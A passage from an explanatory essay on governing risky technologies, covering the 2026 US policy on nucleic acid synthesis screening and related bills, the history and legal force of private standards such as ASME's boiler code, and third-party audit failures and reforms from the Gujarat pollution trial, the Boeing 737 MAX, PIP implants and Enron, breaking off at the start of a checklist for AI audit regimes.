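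Biden's order had also required NIST to write technical specifications and the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither agency had finished when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Universities would have had to rely largely on a supplier's own assurance that its screening worked.

Nine days after the requirement was due to start, Trump's May 2025 order on biological research directed officials to "revise or replace" the framework, according to the health department's ASPR page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Epstein and colleagues treat the framework as rescinded. Some scientists thought the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied, while others believed the framework had replaced it, so nothing was in force.

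The new version was due in August 2025. In June, Mackelprang (2025) of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium proposed in *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* that grant holders buy only from companies whose sequence screening had passed an outside assessment, with the assessments completed by January 2026. The government issued its policy 15 months late, but it also required outside verification.

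### The policy of 5 November 2026

The new National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening requires everyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grant holder, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a supplier must use a screening service or program that NIST has verified, check its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years to qualify.

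Under the policy, NIST writes the standards for screening and verification, maintains the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for determining what belongs on it, and tests both screeners and suppliers with mock attacks. Companies had asked HHS for such a list in 2010. The tests replace the declarations that suppliers made about themselves under the 2024 framework.

The screeners are regulatory intermediaries, and suppliers may well prefer a lenient one that holds up fewer orders. The policy limits this temptation by having NIST test the screeners. It also requires screeners to report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a supplier can't simply ignore a warning to save a sale.

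The policy also treats benchtop synthesisers more like suppliers by controlling what their owners make with them, whereas the 2024 framework dealt mainly with who could buy them. A machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

Grant holders who break the rules face much the same penalties as under the July policy on high-risk research. One scientist's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to check what their laboratories buy.

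Suppliers risk losing business instead. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company sells $10 million of DNA a year at a 20 per cent profit margin, and that $6 million of it goes to federally funded laboratories. Losing those customers would reduce its annual profit by $1.2 million, so it has reason to qualify if verified screening costs less than that. A company with only private customers faces no such loss. NTI points out that even a supplier serving both kinds of customer need not screen the private ones. It might run all its orders through the same software for convenience, but it could still save money by doing fewer follow-up checks on private orders.

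The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. They should be fully in force in October 2027. By then NIST has to write its standards and verify enough screeners for suppliers to qualify, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, welcomed the move from voluntary screening to verification but doubted whether the money would arrive. If NIST falls behind, the government may have to delay the rules or leave scientists with too few certified suppliers.

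Other specialists gave the policy qualified support. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought it would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some key terms vague and expected it to create much more work for university biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall noted that it applies only to newly made benchtop machines and merely encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. She added that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch, and wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In 2010 Gronvall had praised the voluntary guidance and resisted calls for stricter oversight, but by 2021 she was testifying for the Maryland bill.

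Some critics consider screening requirements largely performative because universities already oversee their scientists. Others have long argued that turning DNA into a working pathogen takes practical skills that a novice can't learn from a published sequence. Both arguments are good reasons not to rely on screening alone. But institutional oversight does little about customers who have no institution, and screening is supposed to stop them even if they have the skills. The danger is hardest to judge for misuse assisted by AI, which might give more people those skills.

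### Covering everyone else

In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. It would direct the Commerce Department to require every provider in the American market to screen its orders and customers, regardless of who funded the research. Commerce would also publish a list of dangerous sequences. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing biosecurity tools, and the government would have to review its existing powers and fill the gaps.

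A law would also be harder to undo than the November policy. There is also a narrower House bill, and NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027. Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018, and see this as a sign of political momentum. But the 18 include letters, reports and announcements, and none is a law that requires private companies to screen.

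Many of the companies that would have to comply support legislation. In June 2026 American DNA manufacturers joined scientists, former officials and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI in an open letter calling for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) from FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories warned that bad actors' lack of knowledge, which has kept them from obtaining biological weapons, might become a much weaker barrier. Three weeks later Ossoff (2026), a Democratic senator, quoted the warning in a letter to the White House science office. The November policy was already long overdue by then, so the letter's effect on it is unclear.

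The AI executives were asking for rules that would mostly cost other companies money. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* observes that the burden of screening falls mainly on DNA suppliers, not AI developers. The suppliers' support is more striking, but it also serves their commercial interests, because companies that already pay for screening would no longer lose business to those that don't.

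Mandatory screening might also favor large companies over small ones, which have fewer staff to handle the paperwork. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) argues instead that uniform standards would prevent regulatory capture, and cites a British analysis that found about £3.50 of security benefits for every £1 spent. The benefit figure is uncertain because nobody knows how many attacks screening would prevent. Free screening software reduces the cost for small suppliers, but they would still need people to investigate suspicious orders.

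The British government published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and users in October 2024. One recommendation is that suppliers ask customers to update their information every 18 months. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a law that would require every company making or selling synthetic DNA in the European Union to screen. Member states would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expected the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

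| Measure | Who must act | What backs it |
|---|---|---|
| American policy, November 2026 | Federally funded buyers | Loss of funding, for up to five years |
| Cotton–Klobuchar bill | Every provider in the American market | Commerce Department rules, if Congress passes it |
| British guidance, 2024 | Nobody; suppliers and users may follow it | No screening-specific penalty |
| Proposed EU law | Every company making or selling in the EU | National audits and fines, if adopted |

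American rules can also influence foreign suppliers that want American customers. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States make roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases, and think that rules covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. The November policy covers only the federally funded part of that market. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, but no national screening policy. Two major Chinese suppliers, BGI and Tsingke Biotech, have nevertheless joined the IGSC and say they screen orders.

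## Who writes technical standards, and what gives them force?

The federal policy on DNA synthesis leaves a government institute to write the screening standards. In many older industries, a private committee writes the standards and governments adopt them, as with steam boilers in the United States.

In March 1905 the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, switched off its new boiler for maintenance and fired up an old one, according to the New England Historical Society. The old boiler exploded, shot through three floors and the roof, and brought the building down. Hot coals and broken gas lines set the wreckage on fire. The disaster killed 58 people and injured 117. Thousands of boilers had exploded in the previous century, but no American state had a legal code for them, according to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

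A manager at Hartford Steam Boiler, a company that inspected and insured boilers, told investigators that nobody could have discovered the defect. If he was right, better upkeep would not have saved the factory, and only rules for building boilers could prevent such accidents. According to J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015), Massachusetts passed a boiler law in 1907, after ASME helped overcome manufacturers' complaints of "needless government interference". A five-man state board wrote the detailed rules. Manufacturers that sold boilers in several states now had good reason to want a single national code, and ASME began work on one in 1911.

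The first edition of ASME's boiler code, published in 1915, had 114 small pages, and the 2001 edition had more than 16,000 large ones. By then, 49 states and every Canadian province had made parts of the code law, according to ASME's own history.

Insurers do much of the boiler inspection. A manufacturer needs accreditation from ASME before it can put the society's mark on a boiler, and an authorised inspector, usually an insurance company's employee, checks each boiler during construction. Once the boiler is running, state or insurance inspectors examine it at intervals. State officials can shut down a boiler that fails inspection.

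### How a committee reaches agreement

More than 800 volunteers were working on the boiler code at any one time in the early 2000s. Most volunteers work for manufacturers, boiler users, insurers or government agencies, and their employers usually pay for their time. ASME pays its staff partly with income from selling its standards and certifying manufacturers. Federal officials sit on some committees, but ASME states in the front matter of its standards that their participation does not amount to government endorsement.

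ASME's committee members vote as individuals. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits American standards bodies, defines consensus as more than a simple majority but not necessarily unanimity. For safety standards, no single interest group, such as manufacturers, should normally hold more than a third of the seats. A member who votes against a draft gives reasons, and the committee must consider them and reply. If it cannot satisfy the objector, it shows the objection to the other members, who may change their votes. Outsiders can also comment on the draft, and anyone with a direct interest can appeal.

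The limit on seats makes it hard for one group to take over a committee, but blocking a change is much easier. Suppose a committee of 30 needs 20 votes to pass a stricter rule, and ten members work for manufacturers. The manufacturers cannot pass a rule alone, but if they all oppose one, they need only one more vote to defeat it.

ASME issues a new edition of the boiler code every two years. Between editions, the committees can approve a new material or method through a short document called a code case. They also answer written questions about what the rules mean. A legislature could hardly keep up with this much detail, but code cases and written answers also give a few people more influence over what the code requires.

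### Five ways a voluntary standard gains force

A legislature or agency can name a private standard in its own rules, which is called incorporation by reference. For example, Section 50.55a of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations requires a reactor's most important pressure-holding parts to meet specified editions of ASME's codes for building the parts and inspecting them in service. The NRC adds conditions where it disagrees with ASME's committee, and it can approve an alternative that gives an acceptable level of safety. The federal rule on ships' piping similarly adopts an engineering code but modifies some of its paragraphs.

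A federal agency can incorporate only a particular edition of a standard into its regulations. If ASME's committee weakens a requirement, reactor owners must still follow the old one until the NRC amends its regulations. This stops a private committee from changing federal law on its own, but it also delays improvements. ASME's general counsel told Congress that a standards body cannot prevent an agency from incorporating its standards, according to ASME (2026).

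The European Union uses a looser method, which it calls the New Approach and has now extended to AI. A law sets broad requirements, such as that toys must be safe, and the European Commission asks a standards body to write a harmonised standard that fills in the details. Consultants check the draft against the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a product that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone proves otherwise. A manufacturer may show compliance in another way, but must assemble the evidence itself. Kanevskaia (2024), in *Is it really all about the money*, traces how the EU's Court of Justice came to treat these nominally voluntary standards as having binding effects because firms struggle to show compliance any other way.

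Buyers and funders can make a standard binding through a contract. The American rules on DNA screening, for example, depend on grant conditions. Similarly, a builder can require a supplier to deliver gravel that meets a national standard. If the gravel falls short, the builder can sue for breach of contract without proving that the supplier was careless. But people outside the contract, including the building's neighbors, usually cannot enforce it.

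Insurers can refuse to cover a firm that ignores a standard, or charge it more. Suppose a safety valve reduces the yearly chance of a $2 million claim from 1 in 500 to 1 in 1,000. The insurer saves an expected $2,000 a year and can offer part of that as a discount. The insurer has no such reason to demand protection against harm the policy does not cover, so insurance protects third parties least when the firm's cover is small compared with the damage an accident could do.

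A standard can also affect a negligence case, in which a victim claims that a firm failed to take reasonable care. American courts often look at what others in the industry do, but they do not treat common practice as a complete defence. In 1932 a court held tug owners liable for lost cargo because their boats lacked working radios that could have picked up storm warnings, although most tugs had none. The judge, Learned Hand, later expressed the reasoning as a formula. A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

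B < pL

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* is the chance of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss. If a $100 radio removes a 1-in-500 chance of losing $100,000 of cargo, it saves an expected $200, so the carrier should have bought it even if no rival did.

A court may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful firm would do, but need not accept it. The victim must also prove that ignoring the standard caused the harm. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) therefore overstates the law when it argues from such cases that voluntary AI standards, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, already carry legal force. The prospect of a lawsuit still gives a firm some reason to follow a good standard before anyone makes it compulsory.

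### When competitors write the rules

A standard often draws force from several of these sources at once. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that many state and local governments adopted the National Electrical Code with little or no change. Private laboratories normally refused to list products that did not meet the code, many insurers refused to cover buildings that violated it, and many electricians and distributors avoided products it did not allow. A company that controls such a standard can keep a competitor out of much of the market without having to persuade legislators.

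The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's version had a time delay, and it won a customer from McDonnell & Miller, an established manufacturer. James, a McDonnell & Miller vice-president, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the boiler code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, Hardin, an executive at Hartford Steam Boiler. McDonnell & Miller then wrote to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code.

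ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who prepared the reply. A full-time ASME employee signed it, and it went out on the society's stationery. The reply in effect declared Hydrolevel's product unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed it to customers. Hydrolevel asked for a correction, but customers stayed wary even after the full committee replied. The company eventually failed.

The court held ASME liable under competition law, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The majority reasoned that ASME was best placed to stop its officials from misusing its reputation, and that if it were liable only for schemes it had approved, it would have a reason not to find out about them. ASME now trains its volunteers in competition law and gives them specific guidance on answering questions about its codes.

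In the dispute behind *Allied Tube*, the manufacturer Indian Head wanted the National Electrical Code to allow plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. An expert panel of the National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the code, approved the proposal. It then went to an open vote at the association's 1980 annual meeting, where a simple majority would make the final decision. Steel companies recruited 230 new members to vote against it, including the wife of a sales director, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, 70 per cent of the other voters supported it.

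The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had not broken the rules, though they had circumvented them. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, argued in court that it was lobbying the governments that would adopt the code, and that competition law does not punish lobbying. The Supreme Court disagreed because no government had given the association official authority, and some voters had an economic interest in excluding a rival. A jury had awarded Indian Head $3.8 million, which the law tripled.

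A company can be right about a hazard and still corrupt the process for deciding how to handle it. There was some scientific reason to fear that the plastic conduit would give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, and the jury found that Allied Tube had acted partly from a genuine belief that it was unsafe. The association's 1984 code allowed the conduit only in buildings of fewer than three storeys.

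Both lawsuits came from companies that had lost sales and could afford lawyers. Competition law helps residents much less when a committee sets a safety limit that is too lax, because nobody has excluded them from a market. The law may even discourage rivals from agreeing on stricter limits, a worry AI companies share.

### Who wins in international committees?

ISO gives each country's national standards body one vote, so no company can pack a meeting as the steel producers did. A draft normally passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast oppose it. But a company can have much more influence if it reaches the committee before countries settle on a position.

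In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), Büthe and Mattli used surveys of firms in the United States and Europe to explain which firms succeed in influencing international standards. They argue that besides technical knowledge and money, a firm needs early information about the international agenda and a national system that can represent it effectively. A typical European country has one main standards body, which keeps its firms informed and brings a single position to ISO. The United States has hundreds of standards bodies, many of which compete with each other, so American firms often learned of a proposal too late to change it.

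Büthe and Mattli found the reverse in accounting. The United States had one dominant body for accounting standards, while Europe's arrangements were fragmented, and American interests did better. This helps to rule out the simpler explanation that European countries win because they have more votes. The findings on product standards still depend largely on firms' own reports of their influence, and they predate much of China's growth in international standard-setting.

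The theory is worrying for safety standards because a good national system helps people who already take part, and Kanevskaia notes that non-commercial groups are underrepresented in the European standards organisations. A residents' association near a chemical plant, for example, is unlikely to hear of a draft standard on leak detection before countries have settled their positions.

### Are private standards law, and must they be free to read?

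A contract for crushed stone led the Court of Justice to decide whether European standards are part of the law. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on stone from Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and cracks opened in the floors and ceilings. Repairs cost €1.55 million, according to William Fry's *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*. The contract required Irish Asphalt to supply stone that met an Irish standard, which implemented a European harmonised standard (RENFORCE Blog, 2017).

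Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the European standard. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice held that it could answer because the standard formed part of EU law. It left Irish law to determine what the contract implied about the quality of the stone, according to EU Law Radar. The ruling made it harder to call harmonised standards purely private documents, though it did not make all of them compulsory for everyone.

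People still usually had to buy the standards from national standards bodies, because the Commission published only their titles and reference numbers. In 2018 two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the copyright of the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), and a lower EU court agreed in 2021. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overruled both, holding that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed CEN's commercial interests.

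The judges did not say whether CEN's copyright was valid, or how the Commission should provide access in future. The campaigners' lawyers predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", as Euronews (2024) reported. CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical standards, took the opposite view in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). That December, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission sued the Commission for failing to consult them before agreeing to disclose international standards, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025).

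On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice extended the principle. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation had challenged the ISO method that EU law requires for measuring cigarette emissions. The court ruled that people affected by a law must have access to the standards built into it, even copyrighted ones (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access*). The EU would be responsible for the cost. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the ruling because it again left the standards' copyright in place.

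Standards bodies warn that free access will deprive them of the money they need to write standards. Kanevskaia cites research finding that CEN gets only about 4.6 per cent of its funding from selling harmonised standards. But CEN's national members sell most of the standards, so they may lose much more. Higher membership fees could replace the income, though they would discourage the non-commercial groups that already struggle to take part. Governments could instead buy the right to publish the standards, as France and the Netherlands do for some national ones. This seems the fairest solution, since governments chose to make the standards part of the law.

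American law is no more settled. In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled that Public.Resource.Org's non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. The Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress, would let standards bodies keep their copyright in such standards if they made them free to read online. On the day of the 2026 European ruling, ASME's general counsel opposed the bill, calling it "compelled forfeiture" because it would force standards bodies to distribute their work without compensation. He said that American standards depend on private expertise and sustained investment. But without free access, someone living near a plant may have to pay to find out what the law requires of the plant.

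### Measuring a hazard and accepting it

The cigarette case also shows how a test method can change how much risk a law allows. EU law limits a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, while ISO specifies how a machine must smoke it, as IBF Solutions explains. Many filters have tiny holes that dilute the smoke. The machine leaves them open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them. If the holes halve the reading, a cigarette that delivers 18 milligrams to a smoker measures 9 and passes, although neither the legislature nor the ISO committee has openly decided to allow 18.

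Choosing a safety margin for a boiler raises the same problem. Steam at pressure *P* inside a drum of radius *R* stretches its wall, and a wall made of steel with strength *U* will burst if it is too thin. To withstand *f* times the working pressure, the wall needs a thickness of roughly

t = fPR / U

Engineers can measure the steel's breaking strength, *U*, by pulling a sample apart, but they can't determine by experiment what the safety factor, *f*, should be, because that depends on how much people will pay to avoid an explosion. With a pressure of 200 pounds per square inch, a radius of 30 inches and steel that breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch, a factor of 4 requires a wall about 0.34 inches thick, and a factor of 3.5 requires 0.30 inches.

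In 1999, ASME allowed thinner walls for many pressure vessels, largely because steel, welding and inspection had improved. These improvements could have made the vessels safer at the same cost, but the committee used at least some of them to make the vessels cheaper. The choice was reasonable, and the engineers understood its consequences better than any legislator. Even so, they had no mandate to divide the benefit between the people who buy pressure vessels and those who work beside them.

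In principle, a legislature supplies the mandate when it adopts the code. But Allied Tube told the Supreme Court that state and local governments lacked the resources or expertise to second-guess the National Electrical Code, and the court accepted that many adopted it almost automatically. A committee could make its choice of safety factor easier to review by publishing its estimates of cost and failure rates for several factors. An elected body or a regulator could then choose among them, while engineers still decided how to test the steel.

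## What happens when safety checks are left to auditors or to the firms themselves?

An American boiler inspector usually works for an insurer, which loses money if the boiler explodes. Most third-party auditors, outside bodies that check a firm against stated criteria, have less reason to be strict. The firm they inspect chooses them, pays them and can replace them the following year.

Suppose a bad report would cost an auditor future business worth *V*. A false report has a chance *q* of coming to light, and exposure would cost the auditor *D*. An auditor who cares only about money will file the false report when

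V > qD

This can happen without a bribe, because firms soon learn which auditors are lenient.

Governments delegate inspections mostly because they lack the staff and expertise. The pollution regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India, was responsible for about 20,000 plants when economists began studying its audits. Governments also delegate for speed, since a manufacturer loses sales every month it waits for a certificate and would rather hire a private inspector than queue at a public agency.

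### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting plants to hire an environmental auditor every year, because state inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The scheme's rules were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports.

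The board, the auditors and the plants all admitted that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000. An auditor who did all the work at the average price would have lost about 16,000 rupees, so some auditors presumably didn't take all the measurements.

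*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a randomised trial of a different system, which the researchers ran with the board in 2009 and 2010. The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and put 233 of them under new rules while 240 stayed under the old ones.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter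 35,000. In the formula, random assignment reduced *V*, because a plant could no longer reward a lenient auditor with repeat business, and the repeat measurements raised *q*.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges measured pollution at some plants still under the old rules, without warning the plants' auditors. Those auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this to roughly 5 per cent.

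Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the trial did not work only by attracting honest auditors. Some psychologists argue that no rules can keep auditors impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat results are evidence against the strongest version of this view, though it is probably easier to stop an auditor from inventing figures than to remove an accountant's unconscious bias.

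Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules accounted for part of the difference. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good evidence that those readings were genuine.

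The worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board's own penalties probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a plant's pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was above ten times the limit.

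The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had an effect, but every plant under the new rules got this change at the same time. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits. They also warn that the results might weaken after two years if the people repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

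### Gujarat after the trial

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that Gujarat adopted the reforms in 2015, using software to assign auditors at random. The trial's authors belong to J-PAL, a research network. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 review of the state's air pollution controls, is more critical. It examined audit reports on 26 industrial units from 2017 to 2019. Only six reports estimated a plant's total air emissions, and five of those got the calculation wrong. Some readings did not match those from the board's own inspections. The board had not asked auditors about the missing data and did not publish the reports.

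Many of these units were much larger than the plants in the trial. The review did not test whether auditors were lying, but its findings suggest that the board did too little with the reports it received. The state government had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, and about a fifth of the remaining posts were vacant in 2021.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since made random assignment a national rule for environmental audits. Government-assigned auditors may enter a site, take samples and demand documents, and the government can bar those who falsify data. But the rules leave the fees to later guidelines. They also include among an auditor's duties audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the firm behind the project), which is hard to reconcile with random assignment.

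### The Boeing 737 MAX

In American aviation, the manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. It delegates part of this work to a unit inside the company, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The unit's members act for the FAA, but the company pays them. The FAA office that supervised Boeing's unit had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

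The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which relied on a single sensor at a time and could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Both aircraft crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people on board.

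The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "regulatory capture" at the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure and conflicts of interest among the main factors. Good Morning America reported the committee's preliminary finding that Boeing had not classified MCAS as safety-critical. Treating MCAS as a minor addition to an old design helped Boeing avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training.

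Democratic staff wrote the House report, but the Department of Transportation's Inspector General supported part of its case in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). The Inspector General found that although Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance also dealt poorly with new technology in existing aircraft models.

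The critical failure was in what Boeing told the FAA. The agency could have refused the certificate, but it did not know enough about the MCAS flight-control software to see why it should. Boeing's certification unit had a conflict of interest, and engineers with more independence might have raised the alarm. But the rules would still have let the company present MCAS as a small change.

Manufacturers can influence FAA staff too. In 2020, staff of the Republican-led Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

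Congress kept delegation, probably because the FAA could not quickly have hired enough engineers to replace it. In December 2019, Stephen Dickson, the FAA's head, had insisted that the system was not broken, though he accepted that it could improve. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual employees whom manufacturers choose for delegated work, and set fines for managers who interfere with them. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. The Inspector General doubted that the FAA could reliably spot the next serious problem in Boeing's unit through its oversight, and made 14 further recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted.

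### PIP breast implants

Under European Union law, private companies called notified bodies carry out conformity assessment for many medical devices, which means checking a product or firm against stated requirements. National authorities approve these companies, but manufacturers choose and pay them. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer of breast implants, chose the German company TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system. In 2010 the French authorities found that PIP had been using industrial silicone that did not meet the required standard.

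PIP became insolvent, so patients sued its auditor, TÜV Rheinland. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed, claimed €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have seen that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test implants or read a manufacturer's business records. It had to take all necessary steps only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. This standard does little to stop a competent fraud, because the manufacturer will hide the evidence that would oblige the auditor to look further.

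Testing even a few implants could have exposed the fraud. If half of a company's implants contained the wrong silicone, and an auditor bought and tested five at random, the chance that all five would pass is (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent. The weak point in this case was what the law required the auditor to examine. TÜV Rheinland may also have wanted to keep PIP as a client, but the ruling doesn't show that this made it lenient, and PIP was deceiving it.

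The Court of Justice left compensation to national law, so patients' chances of receiving it depended on where they sued. A French court held TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, regardless of whether PIP had systematically deceived it, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. German courts had consistently ruled against liability. Few auditors could compensate every victim of a large failure, so even the French approach may leave some patients unpaid.

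The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test samples of their products. National and European experts also jointly assess the notified bodies. Manufacturers still choose and pay the notified bodies, but may not apply to two at once for the same assessment, which makes it harder to shop around. The stricter rules also caused delays because too few notified bodies had the capacity to reassess existing devices, and in 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to avoid shortages of devices.

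### Enron and the auditors' auditor

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and exaggerating its profits for years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

Andersen's size did not protect it from this conflict of interest. Enron's fees were well under 1 per cent of the firm's worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, so no single client was worth the loss of its reputation. But a partner in the Houston office could depend heavily on Enron for his own success. When one of Andersen's in-house experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

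When the Enron scandal broke, no public body routinely inspected audit firms. The large firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte had just given Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review. In the nuclear industry, by contrast, peer inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could count on an insurer and a federal regulator to act on a bad grade.

In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a private non-profit body supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Board decides which firms may audit listed companies, inspects their work and can fine them. The Act also restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, and required a committee of independent directors, rather than the company's managers, to choose the auditor.

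The audited company still pays its auditor. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported a rule requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt it. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. They also cited research comparing a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

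Andersen's collapse left only four firms large enough to audit most multinationals. Barring one of them would leave hundreds of companies looking for a new auditor among the other three. The oversight board can impose fines and ban individual accountants, but its most severe penalty, barring a firm, is hard to use against these four.

### A checklist for an audit regime

These cases suggest seven questions to ask about any audit regime, including those that lawmakers are designing for AI.

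| Question | Safer arrangement | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
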